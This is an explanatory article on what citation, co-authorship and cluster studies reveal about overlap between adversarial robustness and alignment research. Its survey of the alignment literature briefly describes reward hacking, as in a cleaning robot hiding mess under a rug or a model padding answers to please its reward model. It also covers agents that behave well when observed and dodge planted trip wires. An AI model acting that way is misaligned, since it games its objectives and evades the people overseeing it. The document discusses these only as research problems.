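# Bibliometric evidence on the overlap between adversarial robustness and alignment research

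## What are robustness and alignment research, and how can publication records show overlap?

Adversarial robustness research studies inputs designed to make an AI system fail, and ways to build systems that withstand them. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers or users intend. Surveys and research agendas often put both under "AI safety", a term for research on preventing harmful AI behaviour. The scope of that term varies between studies.

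Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, their authors and their citations, can help show whether the people and papers in robustness and alignment form one research network or two. No known study measures the link directly. The evidence comes from studies with other aims, such as finding out how fast safety research is growing or which countries produce it, so what it shows about overlap depends on what each measure can detect.

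### Adversarial examples and robustness

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that an image classifier labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. An altered photograph of a school bus looked the same to a person, but the classifier labelled it an ostrich. The researchers called such inputs adversarial examples, and the name now covers any input deliberately altered to make a machine learning model fail.

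Sensitivity to image changes in general does not explain the result. Szegedy and colleagues also added random noise to images of handwritten digits. A classifier still got 51% right when the noise was so strong that a person could hardly read the digits. Changes about a sixteenth as large, but chosen to fool the classifier, reduced its accuracy to 0%.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that a network's response to an image behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixel values. Changes too small to see in any one pixel can still alter that sum greatly if they all shift it in the same direction, and the total shift grows with the number of pixels. An attacker who knows the network can compute the direction in one step. This made adversarial examples quick enough to generate for use in training. One network misclassified 89.4% of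 adversarial digits before such training, and a network of the same kind misclassified 17.9% after it.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

In this formula, $x$ is an input, such as an image, and $y$ is its correct label. The symbol $\delta$ is a change to the input, and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker can make, such as those that shift no pixel by more than a small fixed amount. $L$ is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The inner maximum represents the attack, which uses the allowed change that raises the loss the most. $\mathbb{E}$ averages that worst-case loss over examples from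 the data distribution $D$. The outer minimum represents the defence, a search for the parameters that keep this average as low as possible.

Adversarial robustness is performance measured by this worst-case standard. Mądry and colleagues' best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits against the strongest attacks they tried, and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. Even a network with a perfect score would be protected only against changes inside $S$, which may not include a sticker on a road sign.

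"Robustness" on its own also covers reliable behaviour under noise and on unfamiliar data, where nobody is trying to cause a failure. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) measured average performance under 15 kinds of common image corruption, including snow, blur and pixelation, each at five levels of severity. Unfamiliar data can lead to errors even when it is clean, because the conditions of use differ from those of training, a difference researchers call distributional shift.

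Training a network to withstand random noise does not necessarily protect it against adversarial attacks. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on random noise, the networks still misclassified between 86% and 90% of adversarial digits, hardly better than with no defence. In the other direction, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence against attacks still helped with ordinary perturbations, even though attackers had already bypassed it. They also noted that adversarial work had become so popular that authors often used "robustness" and "adversarial robustness" interchangeably, which makes it harder to sort papers by keyword.

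### Alignment research

Much alignment research starts from the problem that many goals are hard to describe precisely to a machine. Other goals are easy to specify. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gives the example of picking out the tiles that contain a traffic light in a CAPTCHA test.

One response is reward learning. In ordinary training, a designer specifies a quantity for the system to maximise. In reward learning, as Toner and Acharya (2022) describe it in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, the model learns what its objective should be as well as how to meet it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) states the assumption behind this approach, that models can learn users' intentions from data accurately enough. If they do not, the result may be reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score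 in a way nobody wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formally defines a reward function as hackable when optimising it can lower the true reward. One of its examples is a language model that writes long explanations because its reward model associates length with quality.

Oversight researchers study how people can supervise a system when checking its work properly takes too much time or effort. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an office-cleaning robot. The real objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example, so designers use a signal that is easier to measure, such as visible dirt. A robot can satisfy that signal by hiding the mess under a rug. The problem is harder with more capable systems, because people may be unable to judge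 their work however much time and effort they spend.

A system behaves deceptively when it acts well under observation and differently when unobserved. Amodei and colleagues encountered this problem when they proposed "trip wires", weaknesses that designers plant to catch an agent that exploits them. They conceded that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap, avoid it, and do less obvious harm elsewhere.

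Researchers who study adversarial images usually take the correct answer as given, such as "bus" for a picture of a bus, and test whether an attacker can make the model give a different one. Alignment researchers have to ask where the correct answer comes from. The two subjects overlap because a learned reward model is itself a neural network with blind spots, and a system that searches hard for high reward may find them much as an attacker would.

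### How robustness came under the name "AI safety"

Neither of the two early papers on adversarial examples mentions safety in its abstract. Szegedy and colleagues presented a counter-intuitive property of neural networks, and Goodfellow and colleagues presented an explanation for it and a training method.

In 2016 Amodei and colleagues used "AI safety" for the problem of accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They listed five research problems: negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift. Robustness in that list concerns changes of setting, such as a robot carrying habits from a factory floor into an office, rather than attacks. Near the end, under "Security", the paper lists what a malicious adversary can do to a machine learning system as a related topic, alongside others such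 as privacy and fairness.

Yet Amodei and colleagues cite both early papers on adversarial examples in their discussion of reward hacking. They wrote that a learned reward function might be vulnerable to such inputs and that adversarial training might help a little. A citation database would correctly record a link between the two subjects, but it would not show that the link comes from two short passages in a long paper.

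The DeepMind paper *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) then included attackers among AI safety problems. It introduced a suite of small test environments, each with a performance function that scores the behaviour the designers want and is hidden from the agent. If the visible reward differs from the hidden score, the environment poses a specification problem. If the two agree and the agent can still go wrong, it poses a robustness problem, a category in which the paper listed "adversaries" as well as distributional shift. In September 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini opened DeepMind's safety blog with a broader division into specification, robustness and assurance, which the announcement *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* offered as a framework for future work. CSET later adopted the same three categories, defining specification as whether behaviour matches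 the designer's intentions, robustness as whether a system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, and assurance as whether human operators can analyse and understand it.

Later publications define the relationship between robustness and alignment in incompatible ways. Hendrycks (2023), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, summarises a scheme in which they are sister areas, alongside monitoring and systemic safety. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023), by Ji and colleagues, makes robustness one of four objectives of alignment, together with interpretability, controllability and ethicality. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) notes the discrepancy. If robustness is part of alignment by definition, every paper on adversarial images is an alignment paper and the overlap is complete. If the two are sister areas and each paper gets exactly one label, no paper can belong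 to both. In either case the labels determine the overlap in advance, so only the links between papers or people can add information to a bibliometric study.

Language models have brought robustness and alignment research closer in practice. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the forbidden output anyway. Red-teaming, the deliberate search for such failures before others find them, uses attack methods to test the results of alignment training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on adversarial robustness and cites a competition that produced more than 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems in production. This overlap does not settle whether all robustness research belongs in safety. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) argues that robustness is often necessary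 for safety but not sufficient.

### Three kinds of link

Publication records can link two groups of researchers in several ways. Co-authorship is the most demanding, since it usually means that people shared a project. In a co-authorship network, each point is a researcher, and a line joins any two who have written a paper together. The original paper behind Hendrycks's summary joins Nicholas Carlini, whose earlier work includes attacks on image classifiers, to John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who had both worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

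Citation requires less contact between researchers than co-authorship does. An author can cite a stranger's work to borrow a method, to disagree or merely to fill out an introduction. The reference list of *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) includes both the robust-training paper by Mądry and colleagues and the alignment survey by Ji and colleagues, so it links the two literatures regardless of its authors' affiliations.

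Shared vocabulary is the weakest sign of overlap. Analysts count common terms, or convert abstracts into lists of numbers that are closer together for similar texts. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) would count as linking the two fields on its title alone. That classification would be right, because the paper defines adversarial alignment as an aligned model's ability to keep to its intended training objective despite altered inputs. But the same word can refer to different things. "Adversarial" also describes generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other, often with no attacker involved.

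These links need not agree. For example, in a small invented network, Ana, Ben and Chloe work on robustness, while Dev, Elif and Finn work on alignment.

| Paper | Authors | Subject | Papers it cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana, Ben | robustness | none |
| 2 | Ben, Chloe | robustness | 1 |
| 3 | Dev, Elif | alignment | 1, 2 |
| 4 | Elif, Finn | alignment | 1, 3 |

The co-authorship network has two separate parts, with no path from Ana's group to Dev's. The citation network is connected, and three of its five citations link the two groups. In all three, an alignment paper cites a robustness paper, so the record shows the alignment group reading the robustness group's work but not the reverse.

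The pattern reverses if Ben helps with the experiments for paper 4 and becomes its third author, while papers 3 and 4 stop citing robustness work. All six researchers then belong to one connected co-author network, but the reference lists show two literatures that don't cite each other. A study of only one of these records would miss either the connection or the separation.

Sorting people into groups can also hide overlap. Ben now has papers on both subjects. If an analyst classifies him as a robustness researcher because most of his papers are on robustness, the network no longer shows that he does both kinds of work, which is its clearest example of overlap. It shows only the links between him and his alignment co-authors.

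### Clusters, homophily and the chance baseline

Thousands of papers have too many links to inspect by eye, so a clustering algorithm searches for groups of papers with many links to one another and comparatively few to other papers. The algorithm uses no information about the subject. People then read a sample of each group and decide what to call it. Toner and Acharya used a map built this way, with citations as the links, to find safety research.

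Research clusters depend on the chosen scale. A coarse setting might put all of machine learning in one cluster, while a fine one might separate adversarial images from adversarial audio. Papers on two subjects may therefore cite each other heavily even when the subjects fall in separate clusters, so an analyst has to count the citations between clusters to measure the overlap. Many methods also place each paper in only one cluster, so a paper that belongs equally to both subjects is counted under only one.

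Homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group, measures division more directly once each researcher or paper has a group label. If 84 of every 100 co-author pairs are from the same group, raw homophily is 84%, which may or may not indicate a sharp divide.

Unequal group sizes produce high homophily even when researchers have no preference for their own group. Suppose 80% of researchers work in one group and 20% in the other, everyone has about the same number of links, and the links form at random. The chance that both ends of a link fall in the large group is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The chance that both fall in the small group is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. So by chance alone, 68% of links stay within a group and 32% cross between groups.

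Against that baseline, a homophily of 84% means that 16% of links cross where chance would give 32%. Cross-group work happens at half the random rate. With other group sizes the same 84% tells a different story:

| Group sizes | Within-group links expected by chance | Cross-group links, if homophily is 84% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | about a third of the chance rate |
| 80% and 20% | 68% | half the chance rate |
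| 90% and 10% | 82% | slightly below the chance rate |
| 95% and 5% | 90.5% | well above the chance rate |

In the last row the two groups mix more than random pairing would make them, with a raw figure that looks like segregation.

The share of links that cross between groups can also differ greatly for each group, which the overall percentage doesn't show. In the 80/20 case with 100 links, 16 cross. Those 100 links have 200 ends, 40 of which belong to the small group, so 16 of its 40 connections, or 40%, lead to the other group. For the large group, the figure is 16 out of 160, or 10%. The field would therefore seem fairly mixed to members of the small group, even though members of the large group might hardly notice them.

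The 68% chance baseline assumes that everyone has the same number of links, which is not true of real networks. If the smaller group publishes enough to hold half of all link ends, the baseline drops to 50%. Large teams also distort the count, because a paper with ten authors creates 45 pairs while a paper with two creates only one. Analysts deal with this by using a null model, a randomised version of the network that shows what a measure would be by chance. A computer might reshuffle authors among papers while keeping each person's number of papers and each paper's number of authors, then recalculate homophily, and repeat this a thousand times. If the real figure is far above the whole range of shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation for the divide.

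How much of the divide can be attributed to research topic depends on what the shuffle held fixed. People in the same laboratory write papers together partly because they share a building, and laboratories often specialise. If the null model doesn't account for employers, all of the separation caused by shared workplaces will look like an effect of research topic.

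## What did Georgetown's map of AI safety research find?

In February 2022 Toner and Acharya published an early attempt to locate AI safety research through citations. They wanted to know how fast the field was growing, which countries produced the research and which publications had influenced it most. They defined AI safety as technical research on identifying and avoiding unintended AI behaviour, and examined three areas of it: robustness, reward learning and interpretability (the study of how models work internally). Robustness was the largest, with about 40% of the papers, most of them on adversarial examples. They did not examine how robustness relates to alignment. Reward learning is the closest thing to alignment research in their data, but it is a poor substitute.

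### How the map groups papers

The data came from CSET's Map of Science, which sorts the world's scientific papers into clusters. To make the clusters, Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (*AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, 2021) merged four large publication databases, removed duplicates and selected about 55 million papers that had at least one reference and at least one citation. The resulting network had 1.4 billion citation links.

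The Leiden algorithm, a clustering method, then searched for the grouping with the highest modularity, which is the density of links inside the groups minus the density that random assignment would produce. The researchers tuned the algorithm so that clusters averaged several hundred papers. They dissolved every cluster with fewer than 50 papers. They moved each of those papers, and each paper that had only references or only citations, to the cluster it had the most links with. This left 126,915 clusters containing 104.9 million papers.

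Many citations cross the boundaries between these clusters. As a check, Rahkovsky and colleagues looked at 1.6 million review articles, reasoning that a review usually covers one coherent topic. On average, only 24% of a review's references were in the same cluster as the review. Reviews cite more widely than most papers, so the figure for ordinary papers is probably higher.

### From 42 clusters to eight

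Toner and Acharya used three documents as a starting point for their search terms: the DeepMind post that divided safety into specification, robustness and assurance; a list of example research topics from the funder Open Philanthropy; and a 2018 literature review on the safety of artificial general intelligence. They listed words and phrases for each area. The robustness list included "adversarial example", "adversarial learning", "machine learning security", "safe exploration" and "error correction". The reward learning list included "human feedback", "imitation learning" and "inverse reinforcement learning", in which a system infers the goal behind behaviour it observes. A short list of general terms included "AI alignment".

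They then found every cluster in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least 50% were AI papers. A classifier identified the AI papers. Its developers trained it on preprints and the subject categories they were filed under, such as artificial intelligence or machine learning, according to CSET's *Creating a Map of Science and Measuring the Role of AI*.

These two conditions produced 42 clusters. The 5% bar was deliberately low because researchers often work on a topic without using the expected words for it, and their papers join a cluster through citations. The low bar also let in many irrelevant clusters, on topics such as spelling correction, visual navigation and electronic health records. Toner and Acharya read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster, including the ten most-cited papers and the ten with the most links to the rest of the cluster, and kept 13 clusters.

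Finally, they read the titles and abstracts of a random sample of papers from each of the 13 clusters and estimated what percentage of the cluster was relevant, with a margin of error of ten percentage points. They discarded the five clusters that fell below 40%, all of which were candidates for interpretability, on subjects such as data visualisation and robot movements that people can predict. Every robustness and reward learning cluster that reached this stage passed.

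### The size of each area

The eight remaining clusters held 15,197 papers.

| Area | Main content of the cluster | Papers | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Creating and defending against adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, corrupted training data, hidden backdoors, some cybersecurity | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying machine learning systems, some adversarial examples | 781 | 79% |
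| Interpretability | Making models, especially neural networks, easier to understand | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots learning from and working with people, mostly from demonstrations | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inverse reinforcement learning, human feedback, demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
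| Reward learning | People teaching robots and giving them feedback | 435 | 62% or 59% |

Robustness was the largest area, though it made up less than half of the papers. Its main cluster, which is almost entirely about adversarial examples, has 4,406 papers, more than the three reward learning clusters combined. That is 72% of the robustness papers and 29% of all the papers in the eight clusters.

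The raw counts include papers that have little to do with safety. Multiplying each cluster's size by the estimated share of its papers that are relevant to safety gives a fairer comparison. This raises robustness's share of the total because a very high proportion of the papers in the adversarial cluster are relevant.

| Area | All papers | Share | Estimated relevant papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
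| Robustness | 6,154 | 40% | 5,640 | 44–46% |
| Interpretability | 5,004 | 33% | 4,200 | 33–34% |
| Reward learning | 4,039 | 27% | 2,545–2,896 | 21–23% |

The last column shows ranges because Toner and Acharya's brief gives one set of relevance estimates for reward learning in the main text and another in the appendix, without explaining the difference. The two figures are 62% and 59% for the smallest cluster, but 81% and 56% for the cluster on inverse reinforcement learning, a gap too large for the ten-point margin to explain. One of the two may be an error. The choice of estimates changes the number of relevant reward learning papers by about 350, but robustness leads either way.

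Sampling error is unlikely to have hidden a majority for robustness research. Even if every robustness estimate were raised by ten points (capped at 100%) and every other estimate were lowered by ten, robustness would account for between 49% and 51% of the relevant papers.

The 40% relevance threshold matters more. Including the five discarded clusters would have raised interpretability's total to 7,779 papers, more than robustness had. But only about 530 of the 2,775 papers in those clusters were relevant, so robustness would still have led in relevant papers, by roughly 5,640 to 4,730.

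All eight clusters were small compared with AI research as a whole. Toner and Acharya found nearly 2,000 clusters in which most papers were about AI, with over 1.9 million papers in total, and concluded that safety research might make up less than 1% of that total. Robustness accounted for two-fifths of the safety research.

### Why adversarial examples dominated

Adversarial examples appeared in all three robustness clusters. Toner and Acharya suggested that the topic's prestige might have led researchers to neglect related problems, but their choice of search terms could also explain the pattern. DeepMind's description of robustness names adversarial inputs, unsafe exploration and distributional shift. Toner and Acharya based keywords on the first two but left out "distributional shift" because researchers use the phrase in so many areas of machine learning.

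That was sensible for a search, since a broad term would have brought in many irrelevant clusters. But it made research on unfamiliar data harder to find, even though their definition of robustness included it.

Adding the keyword might not have helped much, because a method based on clusters is more likely to pick up subjects whose papers are concentrated in one cluster. Suppose 400 papers on distributional shift are spread evenly over ten clusters of 1,000 papers each. Even if all 400 contain a keyword, they make up only 4% of each cluster, so no cluster reaches the 5% threshold. If the same 400 papers were in a single cluster of 1,000, they would make up 40% of it and could pass every stage.

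A later CSET study of a broader subject, trustworthy AI, suggests that robustness work is dispersed. In *Who Cares About Trust?*, Toney and Probasco (2023) counted the clusters that contained at least one AI paper with a given word in its title or abstract. They found "robustness" in 8,758 clusters and "interpretability" in 4,070. Some of this spread comes from researchers who merely report that their system is robust, so not all 8,758 clusters should be counted as places where people study robustness. Still, the count shows that an adversarial cluster can represent only a small part of the word's use.

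The same study also found adversarial clusters using a quite different set of keywords. Toney and Probasco took 13 terms from a US government framework for managing AI risk, such as "safety", "security", "privacy" and "fairness", and looked for clusters where at least 25% of papers contained one. They found 18, including the closest matches to all three of the 2022 robustness clusters. Six of the 18 were about adversarial attacks, more than any other subject. None was about reward learning, which is unsurprising because that subject appears only when searched for by name, and the 13 terms include nothing about goals or human feedback.

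In an earlier study, *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched publication databases by keyword for each topic separately, without using clusters. They did include distributional shift, which they described as only starting to emerge. They refined their searches until about 90% of the sampled results were relevant, which probably excluded many papers on distributional shift because researchers use such varied terms for it. In their data, which ran to 2019, interpretability contributed most to the field's growth, but adversarial robustness was also growing strongly.

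### Reward learning as a stand-in for alignment

Toner and Acharya included reward learning because it addresses the difficulty of specifying goals. In a May 2022 summary of the brief, Acharya described the area as work on making a system's behaviour align with its designer's intentions. This is close to a definition of alignment research, but most of the papers they found do not fit it.

All three clusters were in human-robot interaction research. Most work in the largest cluster was on learning from demonstrations, in which a robot watches someone perform a task and tries to reproduce it. Toner and Acharya called including this work a borderline decision, because much of it did not seem aimed at giving machines richer or more nuanced goals. They knew of individual researchers who worked on reward learning because they were concerned about misspecified goals, but much of the work had other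 motives, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. They concluded that reward learning "may be a more awkward fit" with AI safety than their other two areas.

The largest reward learning cluster, which includes work on robots copying a person's movements, is a borderline case of safety research. Without it, robustness rises from 40% to 48% of all papers, and from 44–46% to 50–52% of the relevant ones. Whether robustness made up a majority of safety research therefore depends partly on whether this cluster is counted.

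The robustness clusters had almost no papers before 2014 and began to grow quickly around 2017, whereas reward learning researchers were already publishing steadily in the early 2010s. Their three most-cited works date from 2000, 2004 and 2009, all before Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples. Chinese researchers were especially active in robustness, while the European Union came second to the United States in reward learning.

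The two lists of influential papers could not have shared a title, so the lack of overlap between them is not evidence of separate intellectual traditions. Toner and Acharya ranked only papers inside each area's own clusters, and each paper they ranked belonged to a single cluster. Even if researchers in both areas had cited a paper hundreds of times, it would have appeared on one list at most.

Field labels better indicate how far apart the two areas are. Rahkovsky and colleagues assigned an AI cluster to a subfield if at least a quarter of the cluster's papers belonged to that subfield and no other subfield had more. They classed a cluster on "adversarial neural networks" as computer vision and one on "imitation learning" as robotics. This makes it harder to use the reward learning clusters to study alignment. If their authors rarely cited work on adversarial images, that might be because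 roboticists and vision researchers read different papers. Alignment researchers might behave differently from both.

The map may have missed some work closer to alignment. Toner and Acharya warned that papers on reward learning with deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error, might have ended up in a general cluster on that technique. That cluster would not have counted as safety research, even if some of its papers were relevant.

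### The cluster on AI risks and futures

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that set out a technical agenda for the field, was outside the eight clusters, in a ninth that Toner and Acharya described in an appendix. They judged 41% of the ninth cluster's 1,268 papers relevant to AI safety. They called the cluster a "grab bag" of work on AI risk, artificial general intelligence, the philosophy of intelligence, public perceptions of AI and futurism, with a small amount of technical safety research.

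The most-cited work in the cluster was Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a popular book that predicted machines would surpass human intelligence within decades. *Concrete Problems* came second, followed by Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), on the dangers of an AI far more capable than people, and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). Many authors probably cited Moravec only for his observation that perception and movement are harder for machines than abstract reasoning.

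The cluster would have passed the 40% relevance threshold by one percentage point, but it failed the earlier test because fewer than half of its papers were about AI. That test works against subjects that draw on several disciplines. CSET's *Locating AI Research in the Map of Science* reports that computer science clusters make up 59% of clusters in which 10–25% of papers are about AI, and 95% of those in which 50–75% are. The test therefore suits research on image classifiers but can exclude a literature in which engineers and philosophers cite one another.

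Including the ninth cluster would have added about 520 relevant papers and reduced the share of robustness to 43–44%. The effect on the total is small, but the cluster's contents show that alignment research did not fit the map well. One large cluster consisted almost entirely of adversarial research, while work on the goals of AI systems was divided between robotics clusters and a mixed collection on the future of AI, and probably also appeared in uncounted general machine learning clusters. Comparing cluster sizes therefore understates the amount of alignment research, though it is unclear by how much.

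*Concrete Problems* connects several subjects and cites both early papers on adversarial examples, but the algorithm grouped it with books on superintelligence. Its citations to adversarial work remained in the underlying data, but the cluster list did not show them.

### The missing citation counts

The map contained the information needed to measure how often robustness and reward learning papers cited each other. To decide how close together to draw two clusters, Rahkovsky and colleagues calculated the strength of the connection between them:

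$$\text{Strength}_{A,B} = \frac{DC_{AB}}{DC_{A}}$$

$DC_{AB}$ is the number of citation links between clusters $A$ and $B$, in either direction, and $DC_A$ is the number of links between $A$ and all other clusters. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of $A$'s outside links that involve $B$. The share of $B$'s outside links that involve $A$ can be very different. Suppose 500 links join a reward learning cluster with 5,000 outside links to an adversarial cluster with 50,000. Those 500 links are 10% of the reward learning cluster's outside links but only 1% of the adversarial cluster's.

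Toner and Acharya published no such figure for any pair of their eight clusters, and they did not count authors who had papers in more than one area. The brief's only evidence of separation is that the algorithm put robustness and reward learning papers in different clusters. This evidence is weak, because the algorithm also split work on adversarial examples among three clusters, and that split doesn't show that researchers on adversarial examples form three separate communities.

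The data are also old. The clusters come from a version of the map that CSET replaced in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At that time, a search for "human feedback" led to clusters about robots, whereas developers now use human feedback to train language models. The keyword lists contained neither "jailbreak" nor "red-teaming", the terms now most often used in work that combines attack methods and alignment training. Even a complete count of citations between the 2021 clusters would be weak evidence about that later work.

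Researchers also cannot update the study by following the same clusters forward. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which now runs the map, rebuilt it in December 2025. ETO's *Documentation* for the cluster data explains that the new clusters combine citations with similarity between titles and abstracts, and that users cannot trace clusters back through time. For each cluster, the current map does identify the clusters that most often cite it and those it most often cites. A researcher could use these records to study the link today, though shared vocabulary now helps determine which papers are in a cluster.

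## How large is the share of robustness in later counts?

In 2026 researchers used a language model to classify every paper accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). The model labeled 2,328 of the 55,794 papers (4.2%) as being about AI safety. Adversarial robustness accounted for 298 of those, or about 13%, far below the 40% that Toner and Acharya found for robustness.

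The team wanted to know how much safety research these conferences publish and what topics it covers. It did not set out to measure robustness, so anyone using its figures for that purpose has to decide which labels to count as robustness.

### How the language model sorted the papers

The model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read only titles and abstracts. It first put each paper into one of four classes: AI safety, which the team described as covering frontier AI and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It then gave each safety paper one of 17 topic labels and a score for how central safety was to the paper. The team revised the model's instructions several times and acknowledged that the border between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy.

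| Label | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Eleven other labels | 267 | 11% |

Red-teaming has its own label, although much of it corresponds to the attacker's half of Mądry and colleagues' formula and is hard to tell from robustness research. Adding the 286 red-teaming papers nearly doubles the robustness share, to 25%. Safeguards, such as filters that block harmful requests, often serve as the defense. Adding papers on safeguards as well raises the share to 34%.

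Which topic comes first also depends on the choice of labels. Interpretability has 657 papers, more than twice as many as adversarial robustness alone, but fewer than the 783 for adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards together. Alignment training and scalable oversight, the two large labels closest to alignment research, have 621 papers in total, slightly more than adversarial robustness and red-teaming combined.

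The 34% figure probably includes some work that few people would call robustness. It may count red-teaming that asks a model ordinary questions to check for biased advice, and filters that stop harmful requests users make openly. It may also leave out some robustness work, since a paper on training models to resist jailbreaks could carry the label "alignment training". Each paper has only one label, so the totals do not show how many papers would have qualified for two.

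The three conferences accepted 91% of the safety papers in 2024 or later, even though the 2026 figures do not yet include NeurIPS. Adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability passed it in 2023. But the conferences accepted only 105 safety papers in total from 2020 to 2022, so a few dozen papers would have been enough to make an area the largest.

### Why the model found nine safety papers in 2019

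The model classed only nine of the 2,701 conference papers from 2019 as safety research. Yet Juric et al. and Toner and Acharya both found that adversarial images were already a popular subject. If 1% of the 2019 papers had dealt with adversarial images, that would be 27 papers, three times as many as the model classed as safety research of any kind.

The most likely reason is the definition of the safety class. A paper on making a digit classifier withstand altered pixels fits better under reliability, or even general capabilities, than in a class for frontier AI and misalignment. Abstracts may not have helped the model either. For example, the abstracts of the two early papers on adversarial examples do not mention safety.

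The definition probably didn't exclude all such work. Few people were trying to bypass language models' safety training in 2020, so the robustness papers that led the safety class in 2020–2022 were probably mostly about image classifiers and other older systems. The model seems to have included a few of these papers and excluded most of the rest. The team published its instructions and the model's reasoning for each safety paper, so other researchers could test this by looking for work on adversarial examples in the other three classes.

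The 13% and the 40% therefore measure different things. Toner and Acharya included nearly all the research on adversarial examples their search found. The conference team probably counted only a small part of that research, along with newer work on language models.

*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, gives the opposite ranking for 2020. It puts "interpretability and understanding" at 55.9% of safety papers that year, and robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together at 18%. By 2025 the first share had fallen to 32.5% and the second had risen to 60%. The paper attributes this change to safety research shifting towards large language models.

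Small paper counts may explain part of the disagreement about 2020. *Whose Safety?* puts agent foundations, the most theoretical kind of safety research, at 17.6% that year. The smallest total that could produce both 55.9% and 17.6% is 34 papers. If that was the total, 19 papers were on interpretability and only six were in the whole robustness group. The conference team used its model to identify 26 safety papers for 2020, so moving a few between topics could have changed their order.

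Explainable AI may account for more of the difference. The conference team put it in a separate class, so a paper on explaining a classifier's decisions might not have counted as safety research. If *Whose Safety?* counted more of these papers, its interpretability share would be higher even if both teams had read the same papers.

The 60% for 2025 in *Whose Safety?* is too broad to be a robustness share. Interpretability and agent foundations account for another 33%, which leaves about 7% for everything else. Alignment training alone is 20% of the conference team's safety papers, too large a share to fit in that 7%, so it probably belongs to the 60% group. The conference figures support this reading, since adversarial robustness, red-teaming, safeguards, alignment training, monitoring, control, and tests for dangerous capabilities add up to 58% of the safety papers. The two studies may well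 describe much the same literature under different headings.

### How the choice of papers changes the share

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found almost the same robustness share as the conference team, but in a much smaller set of papers. They wanted to know which kinds of safety research Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were likely to neglect, so that governments and philanthropists could avoid duplicating the companies' efforts. They collected papers on "safe AI development", meaning the development of systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. The papers dated from January 2022 to July 2024, and each either appeared on a company's website or had a first author who listed the company as an affiliation.

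Ten of the 80 papers, or 13%, were about robustness. The match with the conference figure is largely a coincidence, because Delaney and colleagues defined robustness as good worst-case performance on any unusual input. That includes attacks, but also a driverless car meeting an unfamiliar kind of stop sign. They had no category for red-teaming, so papers on it had to go under robustness, safety evaluations or some other heading. They also excluded fixes to systems already in use, which may have ruled out some work on jailbreaks.

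Research on human feedback made up 39% of the company papers. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies have a commercial reason to do this research, since training on human feedback makes chatbots much more useful. Robustness also has commercial value because it lets companies sell AI systems for higher-stakes uses such as surgery, but the returns may take longer.

The count covers only 80 papers, so moving two into or out of the robustness category changes its share by 2.5 percentage points. Delaney and colleagues also warn that companies may be especially likely to keep robustness research unpublished because it could help attackers. If the companies had held back five robustness papers and nothing else, the true share would have been 18%. The count also leaves out papers that Google Brain, a separate research group within Google, published before it merged with DeepMind in April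 2023.

Robustness probably makes up a smaller share of all safety writing than of conference safety papers, because much alignment research appears in preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, which counts of accepted papers exclude. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference count, only nine were on control, which is research on limiting the harm a misaligned model could do. Only five were on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them.

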